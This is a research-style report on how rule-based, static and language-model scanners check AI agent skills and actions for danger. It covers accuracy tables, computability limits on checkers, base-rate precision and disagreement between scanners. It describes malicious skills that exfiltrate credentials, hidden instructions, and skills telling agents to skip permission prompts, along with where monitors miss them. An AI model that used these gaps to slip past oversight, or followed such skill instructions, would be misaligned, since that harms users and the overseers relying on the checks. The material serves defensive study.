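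The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in each category, with Yang's labels for the type of threat. The last column shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 judging without the rules.

| Category | Type of threat | 170 rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and persistence | Lexical | 73 | 77 | 82 |
| Files and configuration | Mixed | 50 | 58 | 79 |
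| Cloud accounts and secrets | Mixed | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Build and deployment | Semantic | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Software packages | Semantic | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Monitoring and difficult harmless cases | Semantic | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | Semantic | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| All 189 actions | | 48 | 56 | 85 |

Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but accuracy in three semantic categories did not change. Yang takes this as proof that the limit is structural and that no number of additional rules would overcome it.

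The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Two of the five categories with a semantic label improved, network traffic by 13 points and build and deployment by 12. The three that didn't change concern databases, packages and monitoring, but the new rules were for cloud services, Kubernetes and build pipelines. Those rules would probably not affect the other three categories, even if better rules for them were possible. A fairer test would add rules for databases, beginning with the copy command in Yang's example.

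In this test, the added rules cut the share of missed dangerous actions from 52.9% to 33.3%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 22.4%. The published rates fit a set of 87 dangerous and 58 harmless actions, in which case the new rules caught 17 more dangerous actions without flagging any more harmless ones. At least for the actions they affected, the rules separated dangerous from harmless, contrary to Yang's further argument that a rule against a semantic threat only exchanges a missed attack for a false alarm.

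A second piece of evidence is weaker still. Yang reports that a rule set tuned as closely as possible to the test data also stalled, at 47.6%, but by his description the tuning consisted of the four rules for made-up domains from the older test set. We can infer little from their failure on new data about what a determined rule-writer could do.

The categories are also small. Their percentages are consistent with 20 to 28 actions each, so one more correct verdict would raise a category's percentage by about four or five points. "No change" in databases, packages and monitoring means no net gain across roughly 75 actions combined.

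Yang, working alone, built AgentTrust, wrote the added rules and defined the categories that the rules were meant to fail on. As a safeguard, a second person who was not an author relabelled the 189 actions without knowing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's κ of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the labels fairly trustworthy, but the choice of actions was still not independent of the argument. Yang acknowledges that a curated set differs from real traffic and expects the ordering of rules and judges to carry over, but not the exact percentages.

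### Language models on the same actions

Five language models judged the same 189 actions. Version 2 of AgentTrust normally combines rules with a judge and learns from its verdicts, but here each model worked alone. "Missed" means a dangerous action received "allow" or "warn", and a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | False-positive rate | Dangerous actions missed |
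|---|---|---|---|
| 170 rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| 170 rules and added rules | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

In Yang's results, three judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.7%, although he writes that four judges scored in that range. Even so, every model gave more correct verdicts than the extended rules and missed far fewer dangerous actions, but DeepSeek raised more false alarms than the rules.

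Accuracy counts a "warn" in place of a "block" as an error, so every checker scores lower than it would if it only had to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. If the set did contain 87 dangerous and 58 harmless actions, the original rules got 86 of the 145 right on that simpler task. The added rules raised that to 103, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 140. The added rules therefore gained 12 percentage points rather than 8, but still fell far short of the best judges.

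On the older sets, the rules did better than the best judge, scoring 95.4% against 91.0% on the 630 actions that had helped to improve the rules. The language models did better on attacks that were new to the rules' author.

Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the judge, caught about 95% of the dangerous actions and flagged under 2% of the harmless ones. If the two kinds of action had been identical in everything the judge received, it would have flagged both at the same rate. Most of the actions must therefore have differed in something the model read, and a rule could in principle check for that difference too. The model's advantage is that nobody had to anticipate every host, command and package name that might matter.

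To tell apart true twins such as the two `kubectl` commands, a checker needs facts from outside the command. Earlier actions could supply some of them. Version 1 has rules for suspicious sequences, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it away. The value of these rules remains untested, because both of Version 1's test sets present each action in isolation. *AgentTrust* points out that switching the rules off therefore changed no result.

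### Programs that no checker can settle

A twin stops being a problem once the checker has the missing fact. Another limit comes from computability theory, which studies the questions that no computer program can answer in general. This limit applies even to a checker with all the code, an exact definition of what is forbidden and unlimited time.

The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can do this correctly in every case. To see why, suppose someone had such a procedure. They could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

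No checker can always tell whether a program is safe, because such a checker could also solve the halting problem. Any computation can be built into a program that performs a forbidden act once the computation finishes. The program eventually does harm if the computation finishes and never does if it runs forever, so deciding whether the program is safe means deciding whether the computation halts. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) to argue that no program can guarantee the containment of every other program, even with perfectly specified rules about harm.

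Some of these programs are short and easy to read. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, and computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers and performs the forbidden act if it finds an exception. A checker would have to prove the conjecture to certify this program as safe, and so would a human reviewer.

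Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from one forbidden act to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide any such property for all programs, so a scanner can't always determine whether a program will ever leak a password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether a file contains the word `eval`, which a scanner can always check.

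*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters on what language models receive and produce. It distinguishes syntactic filters, which look for things like words on a list, from semantic filters, which judge what the content means or does. Models can read and write code, so a semantic filter may have to decide whether a program behaves like malware. The paper counts a program as permitted if its behaviour belongs to a permitted set. If that set includes some behaviours and excludes others, no filter can correctly decide for every program whether it is permitted.

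They also concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length. They treat the theorem as a sign of how hard the practical problem is, and point to decades of difficulty in detecting malware.

These results apply to every algorithm, including language-model judges whose answers vary randomly. Pérez-Acle shows that if a classifier used random choices and was right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, someone could turn it into a deterministic classifier that was always right, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

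The theorems concern guarantees for every possible program and don't explain scanners' ordinary failures. SkillsMetric's missed deletion of a project folder, for example, doesn't involve the difficulty the theorems describe.

### Confirming harm and confirming safety

Pérez-Acle also shows that it is harder to certify one kind of verdict than the other. He imagines a gatekeeper with one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. For a forbidden act, the certificate can be the number of steps the program takes to perform it, because anyone can run the program that far and look.

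| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Produce the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A gatekeeper that watches long enough will catch every violation of the first requirement, but a thousand steps without a violation don't prove that the next step will be safe. Likewise, neither a clean run in a sandbox nor a scanner's recommendation of "safe" proves that a violation won't happen later.

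Observing a program can't confirm that it meets the secrecy requirement, and can't always reveal a violation. If the program's outputs for two different secrets have matched so far, they may still differ later. A visible difference does prove a leak, but in some leaks one output stops while the other continues, and an observer can't distinguish a stopped program from a slow one. Observation also can't settle whether every request will eventually be answered, because a later request may go unanswered and nobody can watch long enough to confirm that a wait is endless.

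Whether more rules help depends on whether a finite record of visible events can settle the question. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write requirements to ask for an event where they can, such as a signed statement published before the program acts, because nothing the program does later can undo that statement.

He also argues that adding rules can't make a rulebook complete. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook can't certify it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe even though the rulebook doesn't certify it.

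Someone could add a rule for that program, but the longer rulebook would still fail to cover another program built the same way. The omitted program needn't be complicated. It is about as long as the code that checks certificates, plus a fixed amount. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple certifiers. None of the certifiers approved its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden act within 100,000 steps.

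### A time limit

Real systems often stop a program after a fixed time. A checker then only has to decide whether the program will do harm within *T* steps, rather than whether it ever will. This is always possible, because the checker can run the program for the whole period and see what happens.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must take roughly the full *T* steps on at least some of them. If a checker always finished much sooner, a program could run it on its own code and do the opposite, performing the forbidden act after "permitted" and doing nothing after "forbidden", so the checker would be wrong either way.

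He tested eight checkers, each against a program written to contradict it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full period was right every time. The other seven were always wrong. They included checkers that ran the program for half the period, searched its code for the forbidden operation or tossed a coin.

Limiting a program's memory does little to make checking it practical. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* different states, so in principle a checker can follow it until a state repeats. With only 100 bits, that could take around 10³⁰ steps.

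A static scanner therefore can't be both faster than running the program in a sandbox and correct about every program. It gets its speed by accepting some errors or by giving no verdict in some cases.

### Admitting only recognisable programs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs the gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit but doesn't have to. The gatekeeper can meet all its obligations without admitting anything forbidden if a checkable list includes every program it must admit and no forbidden program. It delays or refuses safe programs that aren't on the list.

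Such a list can be very simple. One of his examples contains only programs that load a number and return it. They never perform the forbidden act, never reveal the secret and always answer, and they are easy to recognise from their code. Linux uses a more practical version for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the operating system's core. Its verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

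Lists that keep out every unsafe program can also reject many safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how many, using miniature programs with three to five internal states, small enough to classify exactly. A list that admitted only programs without the forbidden operation admitted no unsafe programs, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A similar list for the secrecy requirement admitted 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. A hub that used lists this crude would reject a large share of its legitimate skills.

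### How often random programs defeat a short test

To see how common the difficult cases are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and counted it as safe if the forbidden act had not occurred by then.

Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 16-step test wrongly passed 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests with 128 or more steps missed none. Most unsafe programs did their harm within the first few steps.

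Longer tests for secrecy stopped helping after a while. However long the test, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Every rejected program that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless output for both secrets, but at different speeds, so the two outputs had different lengths whenever the test stopped.

The random programs are strings of simple instructions, and their error rates don't apply to real agent skills. The rates do show that the worst cases in the theorems can be rare when nobody is trying to produce them. A malicious author doesn't choose a program at random, so a test that handles nearly all random programs may still fail against someone who knows how long the test runs.

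## False alarms and disagreement between scanners

Malicious skills are rare on public hubs, so most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags a harmless skill. SkillsMetric had a precision of 63.4% in the test by Chen and colleagues, where almost 12% of the skills were malicious. With the same error rates, its precision would be lower on a hub with a smaller share of malicious skills.

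### How precision falls from 63% to 4%

Suppose 0.3% of the skills on a hub are malicious and SkillsMetric scans 100,000 of them with the error rates from that test.

1. The hub has 300 malicious skills and 99,700 harmless ones.
2. SkillsMetric flags 62.4% of the malicious skills, or about 187.
3. It flags 4.8% of the harmless skills, or about 4,786.
4. Of the 4,973 flags, 187 are correct, so precision is 3.8%.

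With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A flag is still informative because it multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by *r*/*f*, here 13, but those odds start at about 1 to 332. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.19%, or one false alarm for every 530 harmless skills. If the higher precision from Chen and colleagues' cross-validation came from the same mix of skills, it would imply a false-positive rate of about 1% and a precision of 16% on this hub, still well below half.

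The 0.3% base rate is illustrative. It is the share of ClawHub skills that an automated review classified as malicious in May 2026, and the true share could be higher or lower. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 12%.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a survey of skills on public hubs, gives a similar result. Regular expressions and a language model flagged 4,287 candidates, of which the survey confirmed 157 (3.7%) as malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed those 157 by hand and judged 95 to be malicious and 34 to be harmless. The other 28 had uncertain intent or created a risk unintentionally. By this stricter count, about 2% of the candidates were malicious.

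Yang and colleagues also collected the audit reports that ClawHub publishes. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 skills with a usable report. If 0.3% of these skills were malicious, only about one in 150 of the "do not install" recommendations would be for a malicious skill, even if SkillSpector had caught them all.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Hubs often run several scanners. This would help most if the scanners agreed on the malicious skills and made different mistakes on the harmless ones. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues (2026) examined how often three types of scanner agreed on 67,453 ClawHub skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses. ClawHub's static analysis searches code and text for dangerous patterns. SkillSpector, run here with its language-model pass, looks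 for risks in a skill's instructions and capabilities. The table counts a status of "suspicious" or "malicious" as a flag.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.2% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
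| All three | 468 | 0.69% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.2% |

Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Cohen's κ was at most 0.08, which means agreement was barely above chance.

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat greater than it is, because SkillSpector flags so many more skills than the other scanners. It flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis flagged 4,434, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. Of the skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 91%.

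The two more selective scanners, VirusTotal and static analysis, agree less. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 8% of all skills. This overlap is greater than chance, but far too small for one scanner to confirm the other's findings.

With so little agreement, the number of skills blocked depends largely on the rule for combining flags. A hub that blocked every skill flagged by at least one scanner would block 52.8% of this registry, while one that required flags from all three would block 0.69%. Under the broader rule, adding a scanner can add false alarms but can't remove any. *Context Matters* (2026) used that rule to measure how many skills scanners flag on the hub Skills.sh, and counted a whole repository as malicious if it contained even one flagged skill.

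### Malware evidence and advisories about agent risk

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal looks for evidence of malware, such as a file that antivirus engines recognise or an address with a bad reputation. A SkillSpector advisory usually concerns what an agent could do with the access a skill gives it. The most common category, with 9,641 skills, covers permissions that are broader than the task needs or poorly declared.

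A skill can have a serious advisory and contain no malware. One ClawHub skill copies meeting notes from the Granola app to local files, using the login session already on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100, but ClawHub's review rated it clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the advisory describes the access the user is accepting and the skill discloses it.

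Scanners can also miss malicious tasks. *AgentTrap* (2026) found that VirusTotal flagged none of its 91 malicious agent tasks, while the best of the other static scanners flagged 50. *AgentTrap* suggests that antivirus engines missed the tasks because the harm was in the instructions, such as a step that sends private data away during otherwise normal work. The tasks were also test cases, so the engines probably had no signature for them.

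Some advisories are better than others at separating clean from suspicious skills. SkillSpector reported dangerous code execution in 0.7% of the skills that ClawHub's review rated clean and 5.2% of those it rated suspicious. For data exfiltration, the shares were 2.9% and 3.9%. Koc and colleagues describe exfiltration advisories as slightly more common among clean skills. The total is higher for clean skills (1,196 against 996), but only because there are many more of them.

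Koc and colleagues regard the malicious skills as their best evidence that the scanners cover different risks. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But SkillSpector's figure is low because it had no result for 192 of the 206. It flagged all 14 of the others. Results were missing for 93% of the malicious skills, compared with about 1.5% of the rest. Koc and colleagues presume that the evidence against the malicious skills came from bundled code or their origin, but that doesn't explain why SkillSpector returned no result for them.

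### Labels that depend on the scanners

The verdicts in *ClawHub Security Signals* come from ClawScan, the registry's automated review. The language model GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them after receiving the results of all three scanners and information about each skill's origin and moderation history.

This makes ClawScan's verdicts unsuitable as an independent check on the scanners. When VirusTotal and ClawScan both call a skill malicious, VirusTotal may be right, or GPT-5.5 may have based its verdict on a mistaken VirusTotal result. Either way, the agreement would count as a success for VirusTotal. The same problem applies to SkillSpector, along with another. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so both models could misinterpret a skill in the same way.

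Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They call the verdicts a "silver standard" and ask others not to treat them as ground truth. The circularity affects the 0.3% base rate and any comparison between scanners and verdicts, but not the overlap figures, which don't use the verdicts.

Two of the six authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and the other four work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They know the system well, but they have an interest in how people interpret the disagreement. The paper attributes it to specialisation rather than to deficiencies in the scanners, but the data can't establish that without independent labels.

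In a small independent check reported in *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people with experience in software security labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved disagreements by discussion. The rates below are weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| ClawHub scanner | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% | 19% |
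| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The reviewers also found a concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so passing every scanner is weak evidence that a skill is clean.

The precision figures are much higher than SkillsMetric's 4%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, including concerns about privacy or money, whether or not they thought the skill was malicious. The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool met this standard. A scanner can have 75% precision at finding skills that deserve a closer look and still almost always be wrong if users take its flags to mean "malicious".

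The pool included only skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March 2026, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

### MaliciousSkillBench

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the labels for *MaliciousSkillBench* from other public datasets instead of ClawHub's automated verdicts. They combined 13 sources and removed duplicates, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They also excluded 34 texts with conflicting labels. One of these, a spreadsheet skill from *AgentTrap*, appeared four times with identical text, labelled harmless twice and malicious twice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels described the surrounding test rather than the skill.

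The scanners tested were Cisco's Skill Scanner, SkillSpector's static pass and SkillFortify. The last column is calculated from the full-set results, using the formula above and a base rate of 0.3%.

| Scanner | Recall, full set | False-positive rate, full set | Recall, three sources | False-positive rate, three sources | Precision at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 6.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2% |
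| SkillFortify | 56.6% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.4% |
| SkillSpector, static | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5% |

SkillSpector has the highest estimated precision because it flagged only four harmless skills, but four is too few for a reliable estimate. It also missed almost every malicious skill. Counting its "caution" results as flags would raise recall to 15.1% and the false-positive rate to 4.2%, which would reduce precision on the hypothetical hub to about 1%.

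The columns for three sources cover 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills that Wang and colleagues set aside to test classifiers on unfamiliar material. On these skills, SkillFortify flagged harmless ones at about twice the rate of malicious ones, so its flag was evidence that a skill was harmless. One of the three sources comes from SkillFortify's own benchmark. When that source was excluded, SkillFortify's recall fell to 16.7% and its false-positive rate rose to 59.8%.

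Training classifiers on labelled skills did not solve the problem. The strongest one, which used word frequencies, flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources. On the three unfamiliar sources, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause because the sources differ in writing style, attack types and labelling rules.

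The low recall figures don't show how these scanners perform on a hub. Yang and colleagues measured 52% recall and a 17% false-positive rate for the same SkillSpector static pass, although the two studies share several data sources. Much of the gap is probably because Wang and colleagues gave each scanner only the skill's SKILL.md file, while Yang and colleagues scanned the other files too. Without scripts, SkillSpector's code checks have much less to examine and its 1.3 multiplier doesn't apply. Different software versions and samples may also have contributed.

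Wang and colleagues note other limits. They ran the scanners without a language model, and they ran Cisco's scanner with an older version of a library than it requires. They also chose harmless skills whose labels were reliable, without trying to match the mix of skills on a hub. The results support a comparison of these settings on these files, but not a general ranking of the products.

### Wrong matches and correct matches on legitimate behaviour

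The false-positive rate combines two types of error. One is a wrong match, where the scanner misreads what it finds, for example by treating an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as a command that runs code. The other is a correct match on legitimate behaviour, where the scanner accurately reports something the skill has a good reason to do, such as accessing a password.

Rami McCarthy's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, a small check of eight scanners, distinguishes false positives from "benign true positives", which are correct matches on legitimate behaviour. McCarthy took the five skills with the highest severity score from each scanner, 40 results in all, and had an AI agent compare each skill with the findings. The agent judged none of the skills malicious. Most of the results were benign true positives, but the exact number is unclear. The summary lists 31 benign true positives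 and 9 false positives, while the individual entries add up to 35 and 5.

Twelve of the 40 results concerned security tools, including all five from the scanner caterpillar. These tools contain examples of the attacks they look for. Another scanner, aid, searches for invisible characters that could hide instructions, but four of its top five results were skills that used them only to control how emoji appeared.

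The check does not measure false-positive rates because it covers only the highest-scoring skills. A single AI agent also made the classifications, with no human review reported. McCarthy separately tested the scanners on three skills from a known malware campaign. The scanner agentvet caught all three, while Cisco's scanner, running without a language model, caught none.

Yang and colleagues examined far more false alarms, classifying by hand 2,790 findings from seven scanner configurations, four of which used a language model. The largest group, at 36%, concerned access to credentials or local data. For example, a scanner blocked Clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because the skill sent its access key to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key. Almost half of the findings in this group involved ordinary contact with such a service, while 14% came from misread descriptions,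 placeholders or keywords.

Between a fifth and a quarter of all findings were wrong matches, counting the subgroups in which the scanner misread the skill or had too little support for its claim. Most of the others correctly described something that did not show malice, such as a standard installation command or a missing list of permissions.

Some false alarms flag text that means the opposite of what the scanner is looking for. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested how well Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector find instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent not to ask for permission. In most configurations, between 23% and 29% of the flags were for instructions that tightened oversight. Adding a safeguard to a skill may therefore make its scan result worse.

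The two errors create different work for a reviewer. A reviewer can usually dismiss a wrong match quickly, because the flagged line shows that the text is a comment or an emoji. The scanner's maintainers can also correct the rule, which removes the alarm for everyone.

A correct match on legitimate behaviour takes longer to review, because the reviewer has to find out whose key the skill reads, where it sends the key and whether a user would expect that. Maintainers can't just remove the rule, because it may also catch thefts, so every new skill that does the same thing sets off the alarm again. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which uses 58,674 regular expressions and YARA rules, treats a match only as supporting evidence and leaves the verdict to a later stage of analysis.

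In the base-rate example, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 4,973 flags would need about 830 hours, or more than four hours for each malicious skill found. The scanner would miss another 113 malicious skills. Reviewing the highest scores first may not help, because legitimate security tools were prominent among the top results in both McCarthy's check and SkillsMetric's scan of public skills.

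Reviewers also can't dismiss a whole category of alarm just because it is usually false. The maintainers of a library of research skills, described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), found that three rules with "exfiltration" in their names regularly raised false alarms when a skill read its own access key and called its own service. But one finding from a fourth such rule was a real problem, which the maintainers fixed.

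## What reasoning about meaning would require

A scanner could resolve alarms about legitimate behaviour without a human reviewer only if it had the facts that the reviewer now has to look up outside the flagged line.

### Six facts that a verdict may need

| Fact | Possible source | Why it may be missing before execution |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | The description of the skill or tool | The description may be vague or false |
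| Who granted authority | The user's consent, or the policy of the organisation that runs the agent | The user may not have set a task yet |
| Data destination and ownership | Addresses in the code, reputation services, a list of the organisation's accounts | The program may build the address as it runs, and code rarely records who owns the data |
| Scope of effect | Commands in the code, or a trial run | The effect depends on what the user's folders and accounts contain |
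| Earlier and later steps | A log of the agent's session | The agent chooses its steps as it works |
| Background knowledge | Security standards, a language model's training, an organisation's own rules | Nobody may have written the rule down |

Declared purpose looks the easiest to obtain. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the file format for skills, requires a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. An optional, experimental field lists tools the skill may use without further approval. Authors can add their own metadata, but the format has no standard field for where data goes, whose data it is or who authorised its use.

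The description is also hard to separate from the behaviour. In ordinary software, the documentation describes what the code does. A skill's instructions can both describe its behaviour and produce it, because the agent carries them out. *SkillConsist* (2026) therefore sorts a skill's content into declarations and implementation before comparing them.

Even a complete reading of a skill's documents only imperfectly predicts what an agent will do. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined 53 skills that had unanimously clean verdicts but whose documents contained an action forbidden by the paper's policy. A live agent attempted a forbidden action with 23 of them. Agents also took actions that the documents didn't contain.

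A skill can violate the norms that apply to personal data even if it describes its use of that data accurately, as *SkillPrivus* (2026) points out. The paper builds on earlier work comparing mobile apps with their descriptions.

A skill's authority has to come from someone other than its author. *SkillSentry* derives the permitted behaviour from the description, the user's inputs and the deployment policy. It includes a requested permission only if the task needs it, so a skill can't widen its authority by requesting more permissions.

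Users often grant authority too broadly. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who clicks "Always Allow" so that an agent can search a sales folder. The permission covers the whole search tool, so the agent can later search the user's home directory without asking. The paper's program, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its tools and records narrower consent. It describes each call by the scope of its input, the destination of its output, the sensitivity of the data and the call's effects. ConLeash allows calls within the limits the user has approved and asks the user about the rest.

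In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 calls that went beyond the approved limits. Li and colleagues promise only that every decision follows the policy "given the abstraction", meaning the four-part description of the call. They exclude malicious tool servers, whose calls might do something other than the description suggests.

Tool servers can supply some facts about scope. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, and a client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

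The risk of a single step also depends on the rest of the session. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a tool that searches email, which becomes dangerous when the same agent also reads untrusted content and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A scan of the email tool alone cannot establish whether the user will install tools that add the other two capabilities.

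Rules can handle sequences if something records them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language for logical rules, because Datalog rules can refer to themselves. An email may depend on a message, which depends on a tool's result, which depends on a secret file, and one recursive rule can follow such a chain to any length. ConLeash also uses Datalog. In one of its examples, an agent compresses a sensitive file before attaching it to an email, and ConLeash blocks the email because the sensitivity label carries over to the compressed file.

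### One credentials file, two skills

Programs often keep their settings, passwords and access keys in a file named `.env`. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that reading this file may be legitimate for a skill that manages configuration but suspicious for an unrelated utility. A regular expression that searches for `.env` raises a flag in both cases.

Suppose the unrelated utility resizes images. The relevant facts could look like this:

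```
reads(settings_helper, env_file).
purpose(settings_helper, configuration).

reads(image_resizer, env_file).
purpose(image_resizer, image_editing).

holds_credentials(env_file).
needs(configuration, env_file).
```

One rule separates the cases:

```
suspicious(Skill) :-
    reads(Skill, File),
    holds_credentials(File),
    purpose(Skill, Purpose),
    not needs(Purpose, File).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the capitalised words are variables. Under this rule, a skill is suspicious if it reads a file that holds credentials and its purpose doesn't need that file. The rule flags the image resizer and clears the settings helper, whereas a scanner that checked only file access would treat them the same.

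Missing facts cause both false alarms and missed detections. In this kind of logic, `not needs` is true whenever no fact states the need. If nobody records that configuration work needs the file, the settings helper sets off a false alarm. If the image resizer's purpose is missing, the rule has nothing to match, so the scanner doesn't flag the image resizer.

A false fact is worse, because a thief can describe a skill as a settings helper. Catching that thief takes a fact that the skill's author doesn't control, such as who is entitled to receive the credentials:

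```
suspicious(Skill) :-
    sends(Skill, File, Host),
    holds_credentials(File),
    not may_receive(Host, File).
```

This rule flags a settings helper that sends the file to a stranger's server, whatever the helper's declared purpose. It would clear a skill such as Clawcall, which sends an access key to the service that issued it, as long as someone has recorded that the service may receive the key.

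Both rules are short, and any rule engine could apply them in milliseconds. Most of the work is in defining `needs` and `may_receive`. For thousands of purposes and hosts, someone has to decide which credentials each purpose requires and which hosts may receive them, and keep the answers up to date. The facts about `purpose`, `reads` and `sends` also have to be right, and an attacker will try to falsify them.

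### Comparing behaviour with purpose without running the skill

One way to obtain these facts is to have a language model read the whole package. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, does this for agent skills. Its auditor works through five questions: what the skill's stated purpose is, whether its scripts, dependencies and settings match that purpose, whether it contains hidden instructions or unauthorised behaviour, what the worst outcome of installing it would be, and whether it is normal, suspicious or malicious.

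Before the model reads anything, the scanner indexes the files and picks out installation scripts, web addresses and executable files. It then searches for patterns such as code that runs a download immediately or reads `.env`. The scanner uses these matches only to show the model where to look.

The model then uses a small set of permitted tools to open and search the package's files and decode disguised text, and it compares what the code would do with the skill's declared purpose. It can't open files outside the skill's folder, and the scanner never runs the skill. Tencent's threat-intelligence service adds facts that aren't in the package, such as the reputation of a download address or a known malicious file. The report gives the location of the evidence, the reasoning and a severity.

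In the credentials example, the model supplies the purpose and the behaviour and also judges what the purpose needs. This removes the need to list every purpose in advance, but it also leaves no list to inspect. The result depends on the model's standard for what a configuration skill should read, and that standard may vary from model to model. When Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran the auditor with nine models on their own benchmark, using the same instructions each time, the false-positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 18.7%.

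The instructions must both guide and restrain the model. AI-Infra-Guard uses criteria written in ordinary language, an approach Yang, Zheng and colleagues call "Prompt-as-Rule". In the related auditor for tool servers, each criterion includes a definition, typical code and conditions under which the model must not report a problem. These exclusions make up much of each criterion because such auditors tend to report too much.

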